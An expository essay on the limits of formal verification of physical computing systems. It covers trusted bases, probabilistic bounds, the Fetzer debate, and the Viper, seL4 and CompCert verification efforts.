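# Can Proofs About Physical Computing Systems Be Exact?

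## What a proof about a computer states

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a piece of hardware or software does what its designers intend. Engineers use it where failures are expensive or dangerous. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2017) notes that an error in the Pentium processor's division circuitry forced Intel to recall millions of chips in 1994, at a cost of $475 million. A proof can cover every case, even when there are infinitely many, while testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

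A proof concerns mathematical objects, and a computer is a physical object that can overheat, lose power or misread a bit. Specialists disagree about how much of the certainty of mathematics applies to physical computers. Some hold that no proof can apply to a physical object, while others hold that real systems can be made provably safe. The dispute depends on a few technical terms, which a very small program can illustrate.

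### The larger of two numbers

The program receives two whole numbers, x and y. If x is greater than y, it returns x; otherwise it returns y. Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial* uses it as the first example in an introduction to a language for stating what C programs should do.

Such a statement is a specification, a precise account of what a system must do or must never do. Prevosto's specification for this program has two clauses. The result must be at least as large as both x and y, and it must equal one of them. Both clauses are necessary. Without the second, a program that ignored its inputs and always returned the largest number the machine can represent would pass. Prevosto gives a similar example of a program that should put two stored numbers in ascending order. If the specification requires only that the first number end up no greater than the second, a program that overwrites both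 with zero satisfies it. The two-clause specification is still incomplete, because it allows the program to alter other data in memory.

To prove anything, one also needs a model, meaning a mathematical description of the system. Here the model can be a function m on the integers, where m(x, y) is x if x > y, and y otherwise. The theorem then reads:

For all integers x and y, m(x, y) ≥ x and m(x, y) ≥ y, and either m(x, y) = x or m(x, y) = y.

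The proof has two cases. If x > y, the function returns x, which is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Otherwise, y is at least as large as x, and the function returns y, which meets the same conditions. These cases cover every pair of integers. On a machine with 32-bit numbers there are 2^64 possible pairs, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

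The two-case argument is an ordinary proof, the kind people write for each other. In a formal proof, as the mathematician Thomas Hales defines it in *Formal Proof* (2008), every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition even for routine steps. Any nontrivial theorem involves so many inferences that a computer has to check them. The program that does this is called a proof checker, and it tests whether each step follows the rules of its logic. A proof checker is one kind of verifier, which is any procedure that certifies that a system meets a specification.

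Most people who write formal proofs use a proof assistant, a program that helps them find the steps. Many proof assistants follow a design that Robin Milner introduced at Edinburgh in the 1970s, in which only a small core of code, the kernel, can create theorems. Paulson explains that the kernel contains a function for each rule of the logic. One function, for example, takes theorems p and q and returns the theorem "p and q". Calling these functions is the only way to obtain an object of type "theorem". Users can add their own automation on top, and if the kernel is correct, faulty code will fail to produce a theorem rather than produce a false one.

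A kernel cannot check whether a statement expresses what its users wanted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, says that the burden moves from writing code without bugs to writing annotations without bugs. This is worthwhile for the larger of two numbers, because anyone can read the two clauses and see that they are right, but specifications of real systems are longer. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, said he had needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem about one operating-system kernel well enough to lecture on it.

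### From the theorem to the screen

Suppose someone types 7 and 12 and wants to see 12 on the screen. The theorem about m mentions no screen, no keyboard and no electricity. For a physical computer to display the larger number, all of the following must hold as well:

- The compiler, which translates the program's text into machine instructions, preserved its meaning.
- The processor carries out those instructions as its manual describes, and its arithmetic agrees with the integers of the model on the numbers in use.
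- The memory still holds 7 and 12 when the processor reads them.
- The operating system delivers the typed numbers intact, keeps other programs from interfering, and sends the right digits to the display.
- The power stays on until the 12 appears.
- The checker accepted the proof because the proof is valid, and not because of a bug in the checker or a fault in the computer that ran it.

The list could be longer. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, reproduces one by Mario Carneiro that even includes "magnets on the hard drive or cosmic rays messing with your output".

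Computer scientists call the items on such a list the trusted base, or trusted computing base. It consists of everything that has not been proved but must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a paper on proofs about the software that controls hardware devices, observes that every proof about a real-world artifact has a trusted base. Its contents depend on the project. If somebody models the compiler and proves it correct, the compiler comes off the list and the new proof's assumptions are added. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, also counts the statement of the theorem as part of the trusted base, since a kernel will accept a proof of a misstated theorem even if that theorem establishes nothing useful.

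The compiler, the processor and the power supply affect what happens when the program runs, but the last item on the list, the checker, affects whether there is a theorem at all. *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the seL4 operating-system kernel, makes the same distinction. It lists assumptions about hardware and unproved code, then sets apart two "of a different kind": that the axioms of the logic are consistent, and that the proof assistant checked this particular proof correctly. According to *Trust*, someone who only wants to know that a statement about a Lean program is true need not trust Lean's compiler, because Lean's proof-checking kernel examines the program's definition directly. Someone who wants to run the compiled program must trust the compiler as well.

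The user therefore has a conditional guarantee that the system meets its specification if these assumptions hold. Some of the assumptions are explicit hypotheses of the theorem, while others are built into the model and are harder to see. Murray and van Oorschot note that formal models of software usually assume a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, which is not always true of real memory chips. Treating x as a fixed number in the model introduced the same assumption about m without stating it.

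### Three ways to fall short of exactness

A guarantee is exact if it allows no exceptions and no error. A bound is a weaker guarantee that puts a proved upper or lower limit on some quantity, such as the size of an error or the probability of a failure. The theorem about m is exact. A guarantee about a running computer can fail to be exact in three ways.

One is that the theorem itself states only a bound. Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers, and it commonly finds them with the Miller–Rabin test. To test a number n, the program picks a random number between 1 and n − 1, called a base, and carries out a short calculation with it. Certain outcomes prove that n is composite, that is, not prime. If n is prime, no base ever produces such an outcome. If n is an odd composite number, at least half of the bases do. A single random base therefore misses a composite number with probability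 at most 1/2, and t independent bases all miss it with probability at most 2^−t. Hurd (2003), in *Verification of the Miller–Rabin probabilistic primality test*, proved this with a proof assistant for an actual implementation. With t = 50 the program mistakes any given composite number for a prime with probability below 10^−15. (That is not the probability that a number which passed is composite. The latter also depends on how the user chose the numbers to test, as Hurd notes.)

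A sharper proof can lower the bound. Reservoir's *Miller–Rabin Primality Test in Lean* contains a formal proof that a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4. But no proof can lower the bound to zero, because the test does sometimes pass composite numbers. For the composite number 8911, which Hurd cites as an extreme case, exactly one in five of the possible bases (1,782 of 8,910) fail to reveal that it is composite.

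A guarantee can also fail when the theorem is exact but one of its assumptions is false. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in *Programming Pearls* (1986). Twenty years later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported a bug in that version, which was also present in Bloch's own version in Java's standard library. The program computes the middle position as (low + high) / 2, which is correct for mathematical integers. But a signed 32-bit machine integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1, and when the sum passes that limit it wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. This can happen only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which hardly anyone had in the 1980s.

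The larger-of-two program can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it decides whether x is greater than y by checking whether x − y is positive. The theorem still holds over the integers. But suppose the program runs on a 32-bit machine whose arithmetic wraps around, with x equal to 2,000,000,000 and y equal to −2,000,000,000. The machine computes the difference as −294,967,296 instead of 4,000,000,000, so the program returns y.

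A proof checker would have caught the slip in Bentley's informal proof if the model had described machine integers. But proof checkers do not remove the problem in general, as a blog post of April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, illustrates. It describes a data-compression library written in Lean, with a machine-checked theorem that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. An AI agent put the library through more than 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The theorem is still true, but when a program requests a block of memory of nearly 2^64 bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping, the sum wraps around, and the program receives a block of about 23 bytes, into which it then reads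 far more data than fits.

The remaining possibility is that the checker accepts an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes to the repaired version, reports that the same bug made it possible to prove any statement.

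Each of these shortfalls can occur without the other two. Hurd's program would occasionally call a composite number prime even with perfect random bits, a flawless processor and an infallible proof checker. The theorem about binary search over the integers is exact and its proof is sound, yet the program failed on real machines. The supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was invalid, although it concerned only numbers and made no claim about a processor or memory chip that could have been false.

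Fixing one shortfall therefore leaves the others in place. A better checker does not correct a design error in the processor, and a theorem that guarantees only a probability of 1 − 2^−50 is no stronger on better hardware. One shortfall can also make another worse. Hurd's bound assumes independent, unbiased random bits, so if the source of randomness gets stuck and supplies the same base fifty times, the fifty rounds provide no more evidence than one, and the figure of 10^−15 no longer describes the program. Shortfalls can also share a cause, since one defective memory module could corrupt both the checker's run and the run of the program it approved.

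In the example of the larger of two numbers, the theorem is exact. If every item in the trusted base holds, the conclusion that the screen shows 12 is also exact, with no probability attached. But nobody has proved those items, and the evidence for them comes from testing, experience and engineering judgement. Can a guarantee about the physical machine ever be exact, or is it always a bound, no better than its assumptions and the verifier that certified it?

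## The argument that no proof can apply to a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that nobody can prove how a program will behave on a real computer, and that better proofs and better computers would not change this. Two earlier papers had attacked program proofs on other grounds, one arguing that nobody reads them and the other that models leave things out.

### Unread proofs and incomplete models

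De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, put it in their own words, generalise it and use it elsewhere, not merely because somebody has written down a proof. One proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's.

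De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever do this for a proof about a program. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, too long and too shallow for anyone to read, and concluded that such proofs could not raise anyone's confidence in software. Some practitioners agreed. One with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that no case came to mind in which a correctness proof would have been useful.

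Proof checkers have greatly weakened this objection, because a checker applies the same rules to every line and needs no interested reader. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no real-life system would ever pass a verifier, but the operating-system kernel seL4 has since done so. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list discussion of the dispute, agrees with them that formal proofs about programs are impenetrable, but does not think this matters much. He recalls that Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, drew the opposite lesson from the same contrast, namely that mathematicians do not check their work carefully enough.

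They also point out that the step from an informal idea of what a program should do to a formal specification cannot itself be formal. A checker does not help with this step, and people still need to read specifications, as Benjamin Pierce's week with a single theorem suggests.

In *Limits of Correctness in Computers* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof relates a program to a model, and that no proof relates the model to the world. His main example was an American missile-warning system that reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack in 1960. The designers had not considered the moon, so a program could have met their specification and still raised the alarm. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, an annotated bibliography of the debate, points to similar cases with worse consequences.

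### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer agreed with De Millo and colleagues that program verification could not deliver what its advocates promised, but he thought they had the wrong reason. In his view, mathematicians publish sketches of proofs, and their colleagues discuss a sketch to settle whether it corresponds to a complete formal proof. If he is right, a shortage of readers is only a practical difficulty. His own objection, in *Program Verification* (1988), concerns what a proof is about.

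An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as comparing two numbers and returning the larger. It has no location or temperature, and strictly speaking no machine can execute it. A program, as Fetzer uses the word, is a causal model of an algorithm. It makes a machine do things once somebody loads it. He held that the idea of program verification depends on an ambiguity between the two, because people prove a theorem about the algorithm and then speak as though they had proved it about the program.

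Three of his critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, reduced the argument to three steps. The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports them roughly as follows:

1. Program verification aims to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but impossible for programs, which they can.
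3. People who try to guarantee the reliability of programs therefore have little to gain and much to lose.

Fetzer called this summary reasonable, provided that step 1 described what the advocates of verification believed and not what he believed himself.

Fetzer also supported step 2 with an argument about knowledge. A mathematical demonstration can be conclusive when it concerns only abstract objects. But a computer running a program is a complex causal system, and people can learn how a causal system behaves only through experience. Experience never yields certainty, so no demonstration can conclusively establish what the computer will do. Fetzer called a demonstration about abstract objects an absolute verification. He called one that relies on premises about physical things a relative verification, and he held that it is always inconclusive.

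The program from the previous section, which returns the larger of two numbers, makes the difference concrete. Someone who types 7 and 12 might reason like this:

- If this computer carries out the program as the model describes, it will show 12.
- This computer carries out the program as the model describes.
- Therefore it will show 12.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. This argument is valid, and its first line is a conditional guarantee, which a proof can establish. But the second line is about a particular piece of hardware at a particular time, and no proof checker can certify it. The argument makes the third line no more certain than the second. Fetzer denied that anyone can reach the third line by proof alone.

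He concluded that program verification cannot, even in theory, be a "generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

### What the advocates had promised

The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of a large society of computer scientists, and some of its readers were furious. In their letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and rebuked the editors for printing it. Peter Denning, the editor in chief, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed the manuscript and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

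The signatories spent much of the letter attacking step 1. They said that nobody in the field had claimed an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that many technical papers had carefully described the limits of verification. They wrote that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. Fetzer replied that the view he attacked was Tony Hoare's.

In 1969 Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, called programming an exact science, arguing that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". Read literally, this is the claim that Fetzer denied. Yet in the same paper Hoare conceded Fetzer's main point, nearly twenty years before Fetzer made it, when he looked forward to predicting a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

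Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain. Barwise admitted the mistake and explained that he had copied the quotation from Fetzer. He added that restoring the phrase does not settle what Hoare meant. An environment can be the physical surroundings in which a machine operates or a mathematical object that represents some of them. Hoare's sentence is false on the physical reading, for Fetzer's reasons. It can be true on the mathematical reading, but then it is about a model. Dudley also complained that critics liked to quote a 1986 passage in which Hoare described computers as mathematical machines and programs as mathematical expressions, but left out what came next, where Hoare conceded that all the evidence was against these principles.

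John McCarthy, another pioneer of the field, took a similarly mixed position. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to the controversy, McCarthy (1989) gives the goal of verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases", with a computer-checked proof in place of the tests. He then lists what can still go wrong with a verified program, starting with a failure of the machine itself. The list closely resembles the trusted base of the previous section. McCarthy wanted proofs to replace tests of the program's logic, but he did not think they would make the hardware reliable.

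The charge that Fetzer attacked a straw man is about half right. Prominent researchers had made statements promising certainty about running programs, but they had also exempted the hardware, sometimes in the same paper. This matters for judging whether Fetzer was fair to his opponents, but much less for judging step 2, because its truth doesn't depend on what anyone had promised.

### The gap between model and machine

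Ardis and colleagues also complained that Fetzer ignored a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these too are causal systems when they actually run, so the same distinction applies to each of them. On his view, even proofs about the hardware leave a physical premise.

Bevier, Smith and Young made a more careful version of the complaint. They suggested following the analysis down to the logic gates, the simplest circuits in a processor. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1. They granted that a physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical function, but they thought the difference at this level was too small for Fetzer's objection to matter. They wrote that denying any relation between the gate and the function would mean denying that physical science is possible.

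A proof that extends down to the logic gates replaces one physical premise, that the computer carries out the program correctly, with another, that its gates behave like their mathematical counterparts. The new premise is much easier to believe, because it concerns a few kinds of simple component instead of millions of lines of software. But it is still a physical premise, and the evidence for it comes from experience. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, was careful about this distinction in a 1989 paper. Fetzer praised the paper, although Cohn rejected his analysis.

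Barwise gave a more general reply, that applied mathematics always has this structure. Consequences derived from axioms about the world are true if the axioms are, and theorems about a mathematical model describe the world if the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that the axioms are true or that the model fits. People still use geometry to measure fields and calculus to predict orbits, and if such reasoning is legitimate there, Barwise saw no reason in principle to reject it for computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* likewise notes that the need to reason about physical devices through abstract ones is not unique to computing.

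Barwise called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought Fetzer saw the difference clearly for computers and that Fetzer's opponents often did not, but he charged Fetzer with the same fallacy about proofs. A formal proof is a mathematical model of the reasoning mathematicians have done since ancient Greece, and it leaves out some good reasoning, such as proving one case and observing that the others follow by symmetry. Barwise concluded that Fetzer and his opponents both accept mathematical certainty about the model and deny it about the machine, but disagree about how much the difference between the two matters.

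One part of Barwise's defence is weaker for computers than for other applications. He wrote that if axioms are nearly true and the world is "continuous enough", then the conclusions will be nearly true as well. This holds for a surveyor who uses plane geometry to find the area of a field, because a field that is not perfectly flat makes the answer only slightly wrong. But programs are not continuous in this way. De Millo and colleagues had stressed ten years earlier that changing a single bit can wreck a program, while a large change may have no visible effect. When the subtraction in the previous section overflowed, the machine's answer was off by 2^32, although the same machine subtracts small numbers correctly. A model of a computer can therefore be right about almost every operation and still be far off about a result. Barwise also made a better argument, that people design computers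 and know how they work, so models of computers tend to fit unusually well. That is a reason to expect departures from the model to be rare, but not to expect them to be small.

Another way to close the gap is to redefine the program. *Meanings as programs* (2025) rejects the distinction between a program and its mathematical model, and holds that the mathematical object is the program. Theorems about programs are then as exact as any others in mathematics, but somebody still has to find out whether a physical computer is running that mathematical object. Barwise addressed the same point by separating a program as an abstract type from its physical instances. He said that proofs of correctness are about the type, while Fetzer insisted on talking about the instances.

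### A specification that nothing can violate

These critics all grant that certainty about the machine is out of reach, so they leave step 2 unchallenged. Ladkin claims to refute it in five lines. He points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", it holds no matter what happens, and a proof with a single inference shows that the program satisfies it, even for a real program running on real hardware. Ladkin concludes that verification is possible and that Fetzer went wrong by leaving specifications out of the argument.

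For the program that returns the larger of two numbers, one such specification is "Given 7 and 12, the computer shows 12 or it does not show 12." Neither a processor fault nor a power cut can violate it. This statement is about a physical machine but can be proved without any physical premise, so it contradicts Fetzer's claim that only inconclusive verifications are possible for physical things.

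In Ladkin's counterexample, the specification permits every behaviour that is logically possible for the machine. If a specification excludes even one of those behaviours, logic alone cannot rule out that the machine will do it, so a proof that the machine meets the specification must use at least one premise about the machine. Without such a premise, the only specifications that anyone can prove of a physical machine are those that permit every logically possible behaviour.

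Ladkin is right that Fetzer's general claim was too broad and needed to mention specifications, but the correction repairs Fetzer's argument more than it damages it. Fetzer denied that verification could guarantee a program's performance, and a specification that permits every behaviour guarantees no performance. The corrected step 2 is that no proof without physical premises can show that a physical machine meets a specification that rules out at least one behaviour, and none of the replies applies to that version.

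### What a conditional theorem is worth

On its strictest reading, step 3 would make program proofs worthless, and some writers have argued that they are. David Nelson argued in *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) that a correctness proof for an algorithm "cannot be relevant" to executions of a program based on it, because the proof rests on assumptions that do not hold on real computers.

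Nelson's premise is often true. For example, as Dudley mentioned, addition on a computer is not associative, because the machine keeps only a fixed number of digits. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A theorem that relies on associativity does not describe this machine. We can fix this by including the rounding in the model and proving a theorem about that, just as a model with 32-bit integers would have exposed the error in Bentley's binary search. Nelson's argument counts against proofs that use the wrong model, but it gives no reason to think that every model is wrong in a way that matters.

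Fetzer did not go as far as Nelson. In his reply to Ardis and colleagues, he denied having called verification useless and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He later wrote in an online discussion group that he had "consistently maintained" that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and he cited pages of the 1988 article in support. Barwise and McCarthy classified it the same way. By that stage the two sides disagreed mainly about emphasis and about whether it was honest to call the activity "verification".

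Paulson (2025), who signed one of the critical letters in 1989 with Cohn and Michael Gordon, explicitly compares verification with physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Newton proved propositions from his laws of motion, and Stephen Hawking proved that black holes can evaporate. These are theorems about mathematical models, and nobody concludes that physics is pointless because no theorem can exclude the possibility that nature will behave differently tomorrow. Paulson therefore holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

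This is a good answer to step 3, but it defines Fetzer's targets too narrowly. A manufacturer could test a verified chip thoroughly and still mislead its customers by calling the chip proved correct. The tests cover a finite number of cases on particular samples, so even proof and tests together do not give certainty. Fetzer's argument applies to anyone who claims they do. Paulson himself praises Cohn for criticising exaggerated claims of this sort.

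Paulson is more convincing on the division of labour between proofs and tests. Somebody who drives a car for an hour can judge fairly well how it will handle a steep hill, but computers do not allow this kind of extrapolation. Paulson imagines a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A proof can cover that case if the model includes leaves, and tests can look for things that the model left out. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that even when all of a kernel's functions are verified, his team still tests code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations that the proof does not cover, and running times. They also check that the kernel's interface is the one they intended and that it works with the libraries people use.

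Engineers can also learn about physical machines from conditional theorems. Suppose they have a proof that a system meets its specification S whenever the assumptions A hold. If the system violates S, at least one of the assumptions is false, and the engineers can look for the fault there. The memory error in the verified compression library, for example, was in the unproved runtime. Paulson cites a similar result for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, where testers found bugs only in the unverified parts. Even before a failure, engineers can use the theorem to conclude that the probability of violating S is no higher than the probability that some assumption is false. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom *Communications* invited to put the quarrel in perspective, took the compatible view that nobody can ever prove that a program will execute correctly, but that a proof can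 show that certain kinds of error are impossible.

How useful this is depends on what the assumptions are about. McCarthy described a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. It must not clear an aircraft to land until it has received the signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question, answerable from its text and the rules of the programming language. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. Proving this requires assuming that the sensors and the radio work, the pilots obey, the aircraft function properly, and no other aircraft are in the area. McCarthy called the first specification illocutionary and the second perlocutionary, after the distinction in the philosophy of language between ordering someone to do something and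 getting them to do it.

Barwise thought that assumptions about the environment were by far the weaker kind, which also matters in the current dispute over proofs about AI systems. Engineers know how a processor works because they designed it, but to model a system's users they may have to describe what those people believe about it, what they want, and how well they can handle a mouse. Barwise noted that many failures of released software happen in situations the designers did not foresee, rather than because of programming errors. Those situations are also the most likely to be missing from the model.

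## How far the machine can be brought inside the proof

Bevier, Smith and Young wanted to answer Fetzer by extending the analysis down to the logic gates. Engineers have since done much of this, one layer at a time. Suppose they have proved that a program meets its specification S, assuming that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes (A₁). They then model the processor's internal parts and prove A₁ from a new assumption, A₂, about how those parts behave. Together, the two theorems imply that the program meets S if A₂ holds, so A₂ replaces A₁ in the trusted base.

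The new assumption, A₂, can be at most as probable as the old one, A₁, because A₂ implies A₁. The added layer helps because engineers can test a few simple parts more thoroughly than a whole processor, and any confidence they gain in A₂ carries over to A₁. A further layer is worth the work if its assumptions are easier to check than the ones it replaces.

### The Viper microprocessor

Viper was an early attempt to do this for a commercial chip. W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw designed it at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. Its simple design makes it easier to analyse. Viper has few instructions and no ordinary interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current task), and it stops when it detects an error.

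The designers described Viper in a series of models, each of which serves as the specification for the more concrete one below it. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains how far the proofs, which she carried out at Cambridge, had got:

| Level | What it describes | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | How each type of instruction changes the memory and the visible registers | Serves as the specification |
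| Major state | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Complete, relative to the top level |
| Block model | The instruction decoder, arithmetic unit and memory, and the connections between them | Cohn had derived the model's behaviour but had not compared it with the top level |
| Gate level | The logic gates | Simulation only |

The completed proof establishes that the major-state model goes through the right events for each type of instruction, but not that the arithmetic unit is correct. Both models represent that unit by the same expression, which the proof never evaluates, so the proof would still hold if the expression described a unit that subtracts when it should add.

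The block model includes arithmetic. To work out the model's behaviour, Cohn had to assume that nobody resets the machine in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out mechanism never triggers, because the top level describes neither. So even a finished proof would not have ruled out a chip that resets incorrectly.

The work uncovered minor errors in the top-level specification and in the major-state model. None of them appeared in the chips. Production had begun before the proofs did, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents. This separation was lucky here, but it also means that an error could just as easily be in the chips and not in the models.

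Cohn made a mistake of her own. The designers had supplied the block model partly as a diagram, and turning it into formulas took some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description and noticed the error only later, while looking through it unsystematically.

Cohn concluded that nobody can verify a chip or an intention. A proof relates a description of what the designers intended to a description of the device, and she wrote that these descriptions have an "uncheckable and possibly imperfect relation" to the things they describe. "Uncheckable" must mean that no proof can check the relation, since Cohn also suggests ways to gain confidence in it. Specifications can become easier to read, and models of the device can become more detailed.

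Viper's marketers ignored these distinctions. Their promotional material advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Another text made the same claim about the gate-level design, although no formal proof had come close to that level.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Viper's models and its chips came from separate documents. Software allows a tighter connection because people can prove a theorem about the same file they compile and install.

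A prominent example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and one of its jobs is to keep other programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is unusually small, at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. It established functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more.

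The abstract of the original paper, *seL4*, lists four things the proof took for granted: the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the system. On some types of processor, the project no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. Its engineers compile seL4 with GCC, and a separate set of tools then proves that the resulting machine code means the same as the C code in the correctness proof. This technique, called translation validation, checks one output at a time, so GCC may contain bugs as long as none of them affected this output.

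Other proofs extend upwards from the specification to show that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from changing data, learning information or interfering with resources without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had completed the confidentiality proof, which covers learning information, for 64-bit Arm processors.

The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proofs still assume. On Arm, they assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that seL4 manages the processor's caches correctly, that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that no device misuses direct access to memory. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite seL4 itself. Klein told practitioners in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500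 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves attackers and reviewers with the rest.

Defects have turned up where this list suggests they would. The seL4 project's page on its proofs reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. This partly reflects how defects are counted, since a failure caused by a false assumption does not count against the verified code. Even so, more than fifteen years without a known functional defect in about 10,000 lines is remarkable for software of this kind.

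The release notes for version 16.0.0 of seL4 (2026) describe three security defects, all of them outside the proofs:

- On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program with enough privileges could crash seL4 by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use at that address.
- On some Arm systems, seL4 did not properly save and restore one register when it switched between programs, so one program could overwrite another's value.
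- On some Intel-type systems, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together take control of seL4.

The Intel defect was in a configuration that nobody had verified. The two Arm defects also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance and register switching work correctly. The crash had been possible in every earlier version. Four months before, Heiser had listed crashes of the operating-system kernel among the things that verification rules out. That was correct on the condition that the proofs' assumptions held. But the project describes the unproved low-level parts as thoroughly reviewed by hand, and the reviewers had missed this defect. A short list of assumptions is easier to check than a whole operating-system kernel, but the people checking it can still miss errors.

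### Assumptions inside the model

Some assumptions are built into the model and so never get listed. Murray and van Oorschot describe a 2012 theorem about how seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between programs. The people who proved it warned that a processor might have registers that seL4 neither reads nor clears, where one program could leave a signal for another. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the type of processor the proof was about. The hardware model omitted that part of the processor's state because seL4 didn't use it.

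The team responded by working at a lower level, with a detailed model of the Arm instruction set that Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen had built and tested extensively against real processors. They set out to prove from this model that no other state of this kind had been overlooked in seL4.

The more detailed model also omits some of what real processors do. Arm's manual leaves some results unspecified, and these UNKNOWN values may change from one moment to the next. The model represents them all by one fixed constant. One could therefore prove that a certain instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN value, which is true in the model but can't be relied on in a real processor. Murray and van Oorschot think this does not undermine the isolation properties proved so far.

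A more cautious model would let an UNKNOWN value be anything at each step. Such a model is meant to be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything the real processor can do and possibly more. If the model allows no forbidden behaviour, then the processor can't do anything forbidden either. But somebody still has to check that the model allows everything the processor can do.

The seL4 proofs stop at the instruction set. Heiser notes that nothing guarantees a processor implements its formal specification correctly. The specification also leaves out timing, so the proofs cannot rule out a program leaking secrets through how long its operations take.

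### A proof about a compiler

Translation validation has to run again for every program, but a proof about the compiler itself covers all programs at once. The best-known compiler with such a proof is CompCert, which handles a large part of the C language. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state its theorem in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything whose effect C leaves undefined, then the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source program. The theorem does not cover a program that reads past the end of an array, for example.

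*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base of such projects into formal models, components that nobody has modelled, and the tools that check the proofs. CompCert depends on all three. Its models of C and of the processor's assembly language must be correct. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), which adds optimisations to CompCert, lists several unproved parts, including one that turns ordinary C into the version of C that the theorem is about and another that expands some shorthand instructions into real ones. The proof checker must also be correct, and checkers can have bugs, like the one de Moura described in Lean's kernel.

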